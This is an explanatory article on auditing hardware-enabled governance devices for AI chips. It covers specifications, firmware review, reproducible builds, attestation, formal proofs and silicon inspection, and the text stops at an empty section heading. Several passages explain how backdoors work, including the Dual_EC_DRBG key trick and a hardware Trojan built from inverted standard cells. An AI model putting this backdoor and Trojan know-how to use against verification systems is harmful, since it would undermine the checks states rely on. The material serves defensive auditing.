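# Auditing AI Chip Governance Hardware When States Have Unequal Technical Capacity

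## What AI chip governance hardware is and what states must take on trust

AI chip governance hardware is equipment on or beside an AI chip that reports on, proves or limits how the chip's owner uses it. Researchers also call it a "hardware-enabled mechanism". Some proposals would install it in the data centres of rival states so that each could check that the others keep to an agreement on AI. These proposals would also publish the hardware's design so that every state could trust it. Few governments, though, can verify that a chip's design, the code that runs on it and the finished silicon are all what their makers say they are. The others have to decide whether to rely on a device they cannot fully inspect.

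An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The best-known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company NVIDIA, and developers of the largest models use thousands of them for months at a time. The main processor is surrounded by memory, network hardware and several small helper processors. Many of these parts have their own firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that starts and controls it. Many devices accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, so the owner cannot replace it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite reports of 10 to 40 small processor cores on each NVIDIA GPU, some of them in a management unit with access to everything in the chip. So a state that buys AI chips today already runs foreign code in its data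 centres that it cannot read. Governance hardware would add to that dependence or, if the proposals work, make some of the code open to inspection.

### Why rivals might want a device to vouch for them

The case for such hardware starts from an old problem in arms control. A government may fear that terrorists could use advanced AI, or that AI could escape human control, and still refuse to restrain its own developers if it cannot tell whether its rivals are restraining theirs. It could admit foreign inspectors, but they would see models, data and methods worth stealing. A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state complied would avoid exposing these secrets to rivals. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) say they think it extremely difficult to find an inspector that all the major powers would trust, and propose using a device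 instead.

In the literature, the prover is the party showing that it complies, and the verifier is the party checking. In an agreement between rivals, each state is both, so the same device has to satisfy it in both roles. As a verifier, it worries that the device will report compliance while the other side cheats. As a prover, it worries that the device will leak its secrets or let a foreign power switch off its chips.

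Whether an agreement holds depends heavily on the device's reports. In a simple game-theoretic model by Petrie and colleagues, the parties stay in if quick detection keeps a cheat's chance of winning the AI race at 75% or less, if they put the risk of catastrophe from an uncoordinated race at 10% or more, and if they consider winning less than about one and a half times as good as keeping the present balance of power. The hardware provides the quick detection. If a compromised device passes false reports, the cheat gains time and the first condition may no longer hold.

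### The flexHEG design

In a proposal commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, Petrie and colleagues describe a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, with two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small programmable chip on the path between the AI chip and everything outside it, where it can read the data and instructions passing in either direction. The secure enclosure is a casing around both chips that detects tampering. If someone tries to open it, it wipes the secrets inside, including the private key the device uses to sign its reports. A stricter version also blows microscopic fuses on the AI chip, permanently disabling it. The tamper circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

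Suppose two states agree to limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train any model. The guarantee processor on each chip counts the chip's operations and shares the count, encrypted and signed, with the other guarantee processors in the cluster. Together they produce one signed statement that training the model took fewer operations than the limit. The verifier checks the signature without learning the exact count or how the model works. The verifier also needs an attestation, a signed statement from the device identifying the firmware it is running, because someone could have written firmware that reports a false count.

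The same hardware could confirm roughly where a chip is, or run an agreed safety test on a model without showing the model to the tester. Parties could use the hardware only for verification, or they could also have the guarantee processor block anything that breaks the rules. Those rules could be set and changed by the chip's owner, by a group of states voting by quorum, or through some arrangement in between. To keep firmware current, the guarantee processor could stop the chip from running unless its owner installs an update at a fixed interval. Petrie and colleagues suggest every three months as an example.

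Petrie and colleagues write that all parties could trust these devices only if the design were fully open source, auditable, and able to resist tampering even by states. Petrie and Aarne turn this into requirements. Three of the 25 on their list concern the builders' honesty: no backdoors for surveillance or control, no intentional security flaws, and a way for third parties to verify that the system works as it should. They also argue, sensibly, for putting the checking into a separate processor, because it can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator, doesn't need to be as fast, and can have its design published without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets.

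### Published, auditable, audited

People who argue for open hardware tend to conflate published, auditable and audited designs, which a government should distinguish. A published design is one whose files anyone can download. An auditable design is one that a competent party with the right tools and access could check against its stated purpose. An audited design is one that a named party has checked, in a particular version, with a result that party will stand behind.

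Publishing a chip's design files is easy, but whether the design can be audited depends partly on how its makers built it, which is why Petrie and Aarne want a small processor, and partly on the auditor's expertise. Files that a large chip company could review in some months are of little use to a ministry with no chip engineers. An auditor also cannot tell from the files what a factory made with them. Audits must be repeated when the firmware changes, so an update every three months would mean examining four versions a year.

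Petrie and colleagues expect trust to require inspection as well as publication. In their sketch of how flexHEGs might come into international use, states share design documents and source code, go through each design decision with experts from the other side, investigate anything that cannot be justified, and take sampled components apart to compare them with the documents. They concede that the first systems would not be entirely trustworthy, since no international body would have supervised the chips' production. The claim that openness lets all parties trust the device therefore assumes that all parties have experts to send. A state without experts can receive the files but must rely on what others say about them.

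### The chain of claims behind a signed report

A verifier that accepts a flexHEG's report accepts much more than its signature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) analyses the security of verification technology at every layer, from the hardware up. Applying this approach to a flexHEG, from drafting to daily use, gives seven claims that the verifier accepts along with the report.

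1. The specification does what the parties agreed. "No training run above a certain size" has to become an exact definition of an operation, a training run and a cluster of chips. A flawless device that applies a loose definition lets the cheat through. Baker and colleagues add a difficulty that no device can remove: a limit on operations, or on a test score, may turn out not to track the danger that worried the parties.

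2. The design holds no backdoor, meaning a deliberately hidden way to control, disable or read from the device. A backdoor can sit in the processor's circuits or in the firmware's source code, and a clever one looks like an ordinary mistake. This may be why Petrie and Aarne list intentional flaws as well as backdoors.

3. The binary comes from the published source. Reviewers read source code, but the processor runs a binary, the machine code that a compiler produces from it. If the vendor compiled something else, the reviewers studied the wrong program. An auditor can test this by rebuilding the binary and comparing the two.

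4. The silicon matches the published design. A factory, or anyone who can alter the files on their way there, could insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the chip's circuits. To look for one directly, an examiner has to strip sampled chips layer by layer, which destroys them. Even with good images in hand the work is unfinished, since Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to decide whether a scanned layout matches the code that describes the design.

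5. The guarantee processor really governs the AI chip and is no decoy. It could be clean in every other respect and still watch the wrong thing. Petrie and Aarne favour an "interlock", in which all data entering or leaving the AI chip has to pass through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read, so that the verifier need not trust the AI chip's inner workings. Quicker options are weaker. A server-management module that plugs into the board sits off the main data path, and an attacker may find it easier to feed it false readings. Parts that someone adds after manufacture may also be easier to detach, or a supplier could divert some of the chips before anyone fits the part at all.

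6. Nobody abuses the signing keys or the updates. A flexHEG accepts new firmware only when enough of the agreed stakeholders have signed it. Whoever steals enough keys, or quietly gathers enough votes, can rewrite the rules. Petrie and Aarne mention that an update could also change the conditions for accepting later updates, so one bad update might hand over control for good. The key inside each device matters too, because a manufacturer that kept a copy could forge that device's reports.

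7. Nobody has opened the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne count four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody has publicly broken these four, though someone did break an older IBM module, and how they would fare against a state is unclear. Engineers would also have to adapt such casings to AI chips, which give off a great deal of heat. Neither company says much about how its protection works, because hardware security commonly relies on secrecy. That fits poorly with a design whose appeal is its openness.

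One false claim is enough to make the report untrustworthy. A manufacturer that has kept a copy of the signing key can produce any report it likes on an ordinary laptop, without touching the device, even if the specification is exact, the source code is clean, the binary matches the source and the chip matches its design. If the keys and casing are sound but the processor contains a Trojan, the casing helps the attacker, because anyone who opens the device to look for the Trojan sets off the tamper response.

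Small doubts about each claim add up. If a government is 95% confident in each of the seven claims and treats them as independent, its confidence that all seven are true is 0.95 to the seventh power, or about 70%. Checking four of them until no doubt remains raises the figure to about 86%. But if one of the three unchecked claims has only a 50% chance of being true, the figure is about 45%, despite those checks. I think even these figures are too high, because they assume that failures happen by accident, while a capable adversary will look for the claim that nobody is checking.

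The breaks also differ in how many devices they affect. Someone who opens an enclosure compromises only the devices they can physically reach. Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evident casing is enough for verification, provided that nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. A backdoor in the design, a malicious binary or a stolen update key affects every device of that type at once.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps (where they place flexHEGs), analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, so a state that doubts its hardware can still rely on the others. They judge that the chip-based and device-based layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until research advances substantially.

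### How few hands make the chips

A few companies do most of the work behind these claims. NVIDIA, in the United States, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns.

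Petrie and Aarne see this concentration as a reason to govern AI through its chips, since a verifier has few factories to watch. For most governments, it also means that chip design, fabrication and often the signing keys are under another state's jurisdiction. A state with no chip industry can send its own engineers to the factory only if the host state and the company allow it. Refusing governance hardware does not solve the problem, because the ordinary chips the state would buy instead come from the same firms and have closed designs.

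### What exists in late 2026

FlexHEGs remain proposals, apart from early work such as a prototype that measures a chip's power use. Petrie and Aarne wanted them ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They roughly estimated that a version built into the accelerator would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began active work. Parts that technicians could retrofit would be available sooner but would have the weaknesses described above.

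Location checks for exported chips are much closer. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, aims to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The term includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and periodic on-site audits would count. Rehman objects that inspections at predictable times let smugglers move things beforehand. Location could also be checked through statements by the company or signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor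 Industry Association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could do it.

In early December 2026 the Act was still a bill, though close to passage. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Scott's approval was the last the measures needed.

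Without waiting for a legal mandate, NVIDIA said on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool judges location partly from communications delay. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a fast reply puts an upper limit on the distance. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but it would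 not reliably distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the strait.

Fleet Intelligence is much simpler than a flexHEG, but it already shows the unequal positions that a flexHEG regime would have to deal with. NVIDIA offers the tool as an open-source project, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), so a cloud company in Malaysia can read the code. But the cloud company is always the prover and the US government always the verifier. NVIDIA also keeps its chip designs secret, so reading the code would settle some of the cloud company's doubts about the software but none of its doubts about the hardware.

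A government deciding whether to rely on governance hardware, in its own data centres or a rival's, therefore has to judge each of the seven claims separately. It needs to know which ones it can check with the people, equipment and access it has, and what to do about the rest.

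## Auditing the open design and firmware

An auditor who has the published files but no access to the factory can examine three of these claims: that the specification matches the agreement, that the design and source code contain no backdoor, and that the shipped binary comes from that source. The usual order is to settle the specification, read the hardware design and source code, test both, prove the most important properties, rebuild the binary to compare it with the shipped one, and query a real device to learn which binary it is running. An error in an early step undermines the later ones, so even a flawless proof is of little use if the specification is badly drafted.

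### Fixing the specification

An auditable specification is a list of properties precise enough that two competent people would agree on whether a device has them. For a flexHEG that counts operations, the verifier needs a safety property, which rules out a bad event. In this case, the device must never sign a count below the true one. The prover needs non-interference, meaning that its models and data affect nothing outsiders can observe except the agreed statement. Both want liveness, a guarantee that something eventually happens, because a device that hangs can idle a data centre whose operator has broken no rule. Existing tools handle safety much better than non-interference or liveness.

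The drafting requires negotiators who know what the parties meant and engineers who can write it as mathematics. One easy check is to have two teams that have not conferred apply the draft to some awkward cases, such as a training run that stops for a month and resumes, or a calculation that a cluster repeats after a chip fails. If their answers differ, the text is too loose to audit against. Matching answers mean the text is clear, though it may still fail to cover the danger the parties had in mind.

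Specialists can misread even a mature specification. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) presents a mathematical model of RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions that a processor accepts. The team proved 131 lemmas about its model but credits the official RISC-V test programs with catching subtle misreadings of the standard.

### Reading the design and the source code

Engineers write a chip design as text in a hardware description language, which software later turns into circuits, so reviewing a processor design is much like reviewing firmware. Reviewers trace which parts can reach the signing key, which commands the device accepts, which debugging features stay active after manufacture and where the random numbers come from. The team needs chip designers, firmware security engineers and at least one cryptographer.

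Most of what reviewers find will look like ordinary error, such as a missing length check or a debug port left open, and they can rarely tell from the code whether a flaw was deliberate. An undocumented command is harder to explain as a mistake. If the reviewers find nothing, that result applies only to the version they read, and its value depends on who they were and how long they had.

### Constants that nobody has explained

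Auditors cannot find some backdoors by reading the code, because the code is correct. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2006. Cryptographic keys depend on random numbers that outsiders cannot predict. Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had inserted a backdoor in this generator.

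The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the two points is infeasible in practice. The generator keeps a secret number t, its state. It outputs the x-coordinate of tQ with 16 bits removed, then takes the x-coordinate of tP as its next state. Suppose someone chose the points by picking a secret number d and setting P = dQ. After seeing one output, they can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits to get a list of candidates for tQ, then multiply each candidate by d. The right one gives d(tQ) = t(dQ) = tP, and the x-coordinate of tP is the next state. They can identify the right candidate by checking the list against the next output, and can then predict every later output.

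The standard printed P and Q in full, but no file contained d. A reviewer could have confirmed, or even formally proved, that a product's code followed the standard exactly, and the backdoor would still have been there. The visible warning sign was that the designers had not explained how they chose the points. Two Microsoft engineers pointed out the possible backdoor in 2007, but NIST did not withdraw the generator until 2014, after leaked NSA documents had made the suspicion hard to dismiss.

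The practical defence is to list every constant and design choice that could have been different and ask the designers how they chose each one. If the designers had derived Q by hashing a published phrase, nobody could have known d.

An unexplained choice may still be innocent. NIST standardised a set of elliptic curves in 2000, each with a seed, a 20-byte number that the NSA supplied without explanation. Hashing the seed gives one of the curve's coefficients. The hash stops a designer from picking a weak curve and working back to a seed, but a designer could still try many seeds until one yields a curve with a weakness that only they know about. *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* describes some special classes of weak curve that cryptographers had already found in the 1990s. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) treats the problem as a protocol in which a central authority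 may choose any curve that, together with its supporting data, passes the public's test. A seed of unexplained origin passed that test for 26 years. In 2019, NIST answered Weis's freedom-of-information request, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, by saying that it had no relevant documents.

An AI model found the answer in October 2026. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result with his own code. The seed of P-256, one of the curves, comes from a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the favourite story before the discovery, that an NSA employee had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and forgotten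 the wording.

This makes a backdoor much less plausible because the NSA had so little choice. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. Allowing 16 candidate curves for each starting time gives about 2³⁰ possibilities. The best-known suggestion for how someone might have rigged the curves needed about 2⁷⁰, a trillion times as many. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the standard contains, and Valsorda found no good reason for the omissions, but his estimate already allows for them.

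A note in 1997 recording the designers' reasons would have made all this work unnecessary. Between rival states, the lack of such a note would matter more, because an accuser can exploit it as easily as a saboteur can. Koblitz and Menezes recall in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that in the 1990s supporters of the RSA algorithm accused the NSA of putting a back door in DSA, a competing method. Designers who cannot give their reasons have no good reply to such a charge, whether or not it is honest.

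### Testing and fuzzing

Testers run the code instead of reading it, using a development board or an emulator for firmware. They can also simulate the processor from its design files before anyone has made a chip. In fuzzing, a program generates huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and records any that cause a crash or break a stated rule. Much of this takes ordinary software-testing skill, although someone has to build the emulator. A failure is easy to demonstrate because the auditor can share the input that caused it for anyone to replay.

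Passing the tests shows only that the device behaved correctly on the inputs tried. Suppose a backdoor opens when the device receives one particular 128-bit number. A fuzzer trying a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. However, testers can record which lines of code their tests executed, and reviewers can then inspect the lines that no test reached.

Tests can also look for leaks. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip that checks a machine's firmware at start-up and supports attestation, so it does part of a guarantee processor's job. IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025) summarises a study of the controller for OpenTitan's one-time programmable memory. That memory holds data for secure boot and attestation, and a leak from it could undermine everything the chip signs.

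The researchers used Radix, Cycuity's simulation tool for tracking information flow. The tool attaches a label to the secret data, then to every signal that the data influences. If the label appears where a rule forbids it, information about the secret has escaped, even if the value looks scrambled. The researchers derived the rules from OpenTitan's published threat model, wrote them as formal properties and ran the simulation. They found a potential weakness, traced its cause and proposed a repair, and the OpenTitan team issued a patch.

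OpenTitan's openness allowed outsiders to find the flaw and suggest the fix. But the flaw had gone undetected even though OpenTitan already had a public design, testing plans and a framework for verifying its security countermeasures. Researchers found it by asking precisely where one secret could travel. The study covered only simulated runs of a single component, so an auditor would have to repeat the exercise for every other part that handles secrets.

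### Proving key properties

Formal verification covers every possible input. An auditor writes the property, the program and a model of the hardware in mathematical form, then either builds a proof that a computer can check or gives the problem to an automatic tool. If the tool finds a violation, it produces a counterexample that an engineer can examine. Often the tool runs out of time without reaching an answer. The work requires formal-methods specialists, who are scarce, and someone who knows the hardware well.

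The best evidence on how this works on real firmware comes from Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). TDX isolates virtual machines from the operator of the computer they run on, and an open-source firmware component, the TDX Module, enforces the isolation. Like a guarantee processor's firmware, the module has to withstand hostile input from the machine's owner. In *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, Beyer, Chien and colleagues (2026) selected 22 of the module's 108 interface functions, covering each class of function and each stage of the module's life. They derived 418 verification tasks from the unmodified code.

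Each task checked one property of one function, such as whether the function that configures an encryption key returns the right error code when the caller supplies an invalid address. The researchers let the inputs and internal state take any permitted value, assumed the condition being tested, called the function and stated what had to be true afterwards. The tool then searched for values that would make that statement false. Where the firmware relied on special hardware instructions, the researchers cautiously let the hardware return any value, so that a proof would hold whatever the hardware did. This also produced false alarms, which they removed by refining the model where necessary.

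A team that included Huang, an Intel researcher, ran six leading verification tools on firmware, with an hour of processor time for each task. Of the tasks, 245 (59%) were solved by at least one tool. KLEE solved 237 and CBMC 117, while three of the other four, including the overall winner of the field's 2025 competition, solved none. Many failures occurred before the tools began analyzing the code. Firmware often reads the same piece of memory as several different types of data, and some tools could not parse code written that way. In *From Benchmarks to Proofs*, Huang (2026) raises the more worrying possibility that a tool may misread such code and return a wrong answer without warning. Huang concludes that "open source alone does not make verification tractable".

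The work took ten to twelve person-months. At that rate the remaining 86 functions would take another three to four person-years, though later work could reuse much of the groundwork. The team was better placed than most auditors would be, because it combined researchers from two universities with an Intel engineer, but it still had to guess what the specification meant where the text was ambiguous or incomplete. It left non-interference and liveness for later because the tools were less ready for them. A state that fears a device will leak its secrets would care most about non-interference.

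Breaking verification into smaller parts can make it faster. Huang reports that, in parallel with this study, Intel and Princeton University checked eight sequences of calls, such as setting up and destroying a protected virtual machine, across 25 functions. The researchers first proved a short contract for each function, stating what it requires and guarantees, and then reasoned about the contracts instead of the full code. All eight checks succeeded, whereas without the contracts each one exceeded a two-hour limit.

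### Matching the binary to the source

Next the auditor rebuilds the binary from the published source and compares it with the shipped one. This works only with a reproducible build, in which anyone compiling the same source gets the same binary, bit for bit. Ordinary builds vary because compilers record dates and file paths, or process files in a different order. The vendor has to remove these variations and publish the exact versions of the compiler and other tools. A competent software engineer can then compare the binaries, excluding the vendor's signature, which only the vendor can produce.

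A match shows that the binary came from that source and those tools. A corrupted compiler could still insert a backdoor into both copies, so a careful auditor repeats the build with a compiler from a different origin. A mismatch may come from a harmless difference in a date or from a hidden function, and the auditor has to disassemble the binary to find out which.

Britain spent years on this problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury to examine the products it sold to British networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's staff needed the same clearance as British intelligence officers, which typically took six months to get. From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the work. The government's senior cyber security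 official chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Outside auditors checked each year that the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre had provided assurance that risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". The board's *2018 Annual Report* offered only "limited assurance". One reason, the trade site Commsrisk explained, was that Huawei's equipment might be running different software from what the centre had examined. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, wanted repeatable builds for every product so that the evaluation centre could routinely match installed binaries to the source code it held. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes another finding, that Huawei did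 not sufficiently control security-critical software from third parties. Without a full inventory of such software, an auditor cannot know whether the review covered everything.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), which covers 2019, calls the centre's analysts world-class. That year the centre had between 34 and 39 employees and completed 42 product evaluations, slightly more than one per employee. It also examined four complete network deployments and wrote five reports on whether binaries matched their source. The Board still gave "limited assurance" because Huawei had made little progress on the underlying defects. The Board also expected the centre to have trouble hiring, since demand for such specialists exceeded supply.

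The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found that Huawei's progress on binary matching by the end of 2020 was in line with expectations, but that the quality of its software engineering and security had not improved overall. The report also mentions a contractual matter that had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to decide which products the centre examined. An auditor that works for a vendor's subsidiary on the vendor's premises can face that kind of problem even when its annual independence audit goes well.

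"Limited assurance" did not mean the Board had found sabotage. According to Li and Soo, the Board's 2019 report ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects. But careless engineering still makes sabotage harder for an auditor to detect, because a deliberate flaw is easier to hide among hundreds of accidental ones, and a deliberate mismatch is easier to hide when builds never match anyway.

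A guarantee processor should be easier to audit than Huawei's range of products because it is one small device and its designers could insist on reproducible builds from the start. Britain asked for them after the equipment was already in its networks. It had years of access to the source code and dozens of vetted specialists, but it still depended on Huawei to change how the company built its software. A smaller customer would find it harder to get that change.

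### Checking attestation on a device

The auditor now has a binary that matches the reviewed source and can compute its hash, a short digital fingerprint. The auditor must still confirm that a real device is running that binary. To do so, the auditor sends the device a fresh random number, which prevents a cheater from replaying an old report. The device uses its private key to sign this number together with the firmware hash it computes at startup. The auditor then verifies the signature, traces the device's certificate back to the manufacturer and checks that the two hashes match.

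The work requires knowledge of applied cryptography, a few sample devices and perhaps a week of an engineer's time once the tools exist. A sensible auditor also confirms that loading altered firmware onto a test device changes the report. Signs of trouble include a hash that matches no reviewed version, a device that still accepts a superseded version, or two devices with the same key.

A pass shows that someone with the device's key signed the right hash, but not that the key is uncopied or that the circuits that computed the hash match the published design. Checking the circuits requires inspecting the silicon. The start-up circuits need especially close scrutiny because all later reports depend on them. Baker and colleagues list a thoroughly vetted, open-source design for secure boot in AI chips as a remaining research task.

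### How AI changes the cost

Until recently, formal proof took too much work for most projects. The standard reference is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Software converted each library's existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines and that the model also found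 and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates what the newer work proves. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. Claude's proofs show only that particular test programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, in a modelled computing environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A guarantee processor that always reported zero operations would pass a test of that kind, and so would one with a backdoor that never caused a crash.

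The small teaching operating system xv6 is a closer match for a guarantee processor. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified its compiled form on RISC-V, proving that the kernel does not crash and that a few programs run correctly on it. The project found 11 bugs in the kernel. Like the TDX study, it did not cover liveness or non-interference.

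Both projects worked on compiled code, which also eases the problem Britain had with Huawei. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that a proof about the binary does not depend on the compiler being free of bugs. An auditor could prove a property of the exact bytes in the device even if the vendor's build was not reproducible. Rebuilding the binary from source would still be worthwhile, because a proof covers only the properties someone thought to state. If the rebuilt binary matched the one in the device, everything the reviewers learned from the source would apply to the device's binary too.

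Checking a formal proof takes far less work than finding one, and for a state with few specialists this is the most useful property of formal proofs. Finding a proof means searching an enormous number of possible steps, most of which do not lead to a proof. A checker only has to confirm that each finished step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI is well suited to finding proofs because a small, verified checking program rejects any invalid proof, so the model's errors do no harm. A proof of 600,000 lines, about the average for each binary in Anthropic's project, is too long for a person to check but routine for a computer.

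A ministry could accept a proof from the vendor, a rival state or an AI model that it doesn't trust, and run the checker on its own machines. Whoever has the best models would do the more demanding work of finding the proof. A hostile proof writer might try to exploit a bug in the checker, so running a second, independently written checker is a reasonable precaution.

The checker cannot determine whether the theorem is the right one to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used AI agents in 1,595 sessions to build proofs about a compression library, but humans approved every specification and model.

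Suppose a vendor offers a proof that its device's reported count "never exceeds the true count", and the checker accepts it. The theorem rules out overcounting, which would worry the prover, but a device that always reports zero also satisfies it. The verifier needed a guarantee that the reported count is never below the true count. A reviewer can spot this without knowing how to build proofs, but they need to be able to read a formal statement closely and know what their government wanted from the agreement.

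The assumptions about the hardware need the same scrutiny. The xv6 team found a bug in the RISC-V model it relied on, so some theorems proved about the model might have been false of a real chip. Its results also assume that one processor core's memory operations become visible to the other cores in a particular order. If a guarantee processor reorders those operations more freely than the model allows, the proof remains valid but does not apply to that device. The state relying on the proof needs someone who knows enough to ask whether the device meets these assumptions.

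## Checking the manufactured chips and the factory

Reviewing the open design and firmware does not show an auditor whether a manufactured chip's circuits match that design. Attestation does not show this either, because it relies on those same circuits. A hardware Trojan could supply the hash that auditors expect while the chip runs other code, or leak the signing key to anyone who sends the right message. No update can remove the Trojan, because updates cannot change the circuits.

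A Trojan can be very small. Engineers assemble digital chips from standard cells, ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation such as inverting a signal. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) altered the layout of Ibex, the open-source RISC-V processor core that OpenTitan uses. They replaced two cells with cells that give the opposite output in a version for a 28-nanometre (nm) manufacturing process, and three in a version for an older, coarser 65 nm process. The circuit that checks whether a program may perform a protected operation then always allowed it. On a chip with either layout, any program could read secret keys or bypass secure boot, regardless of what had been proved about the firmware.

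The team never manufactured the altered design. Users would also notice this crude version once a program did something it should not be allowed to do. A Trojan that stays dormant until triggered would be harder to notice but would need many more cells.

### From the finished chip back to the design

Examiners check silicon by working backwards from the finished chip. They should draw the samples at random themselves, so that the factory cannot hand over clean ones. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on reverse-engineering hardware, describes the next steps. Examiners dissolve a plastic package with acid or mill off a metal lid. They often cut through one chip first to measure its layers, then strip the layers from the others with chemicals, polishing or an ion beam. They need to keep the surface flat and stop at the right depth, because stopping too early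 leaves residue over the circuit and stopping too late destroys part of the next layer.

Analysts photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface. Each picture covers only a tiny area, so software stitches the overlapping pictures together and aligns each layer with its neighbours. It also identifies the transistors, the wires and the vias, which are vertical connections between layers. People still have to correct the software's mistakes, and Karadağ and colleagues consider full automation unrealistic. One slip can ruin a chip, so a perfect result requires several samples of the same design.

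The pictures then have to match the layout that the designers sent to the factory, and the layout has to match the design code that reviewers read. Comparing the pictures with the layout is mostly geometry, though the examiner has to recognise harmless filler shapes that factories add. To check the layout against the design code, the examiner can work out which logic gates the layout contains and how they connect, then use software to test whether that circuit is logically equivalent to the published one. The examiner can also rerun the design software that produced the layout. Baker and colleagues point out that this software may give a different layout each time, and that running it for a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. A small guarantee processor should need far fewer.

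Publishing the design code does not by itself give examiners the layout, because the layout contains the factory's standard cells, which factories usually treat as trade secrets. Karadağ and colleagues say researchers can legally publish chip images with the matching layout only if both the design and the factory's process kit are open. A state may therefore need a confidentiality agreement with the factory to check a device, even if the device's design is public.

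Delayering can also let examiners check start-up code that attestation may misreport. The factory often writes the first code a chip runs into read-only memory, and malicious code there could hide itself when the device reports on its firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest delayering and scanning that memory, so that examiners can read the code without relying on the chip's own report.

### A trial on four generations of chips

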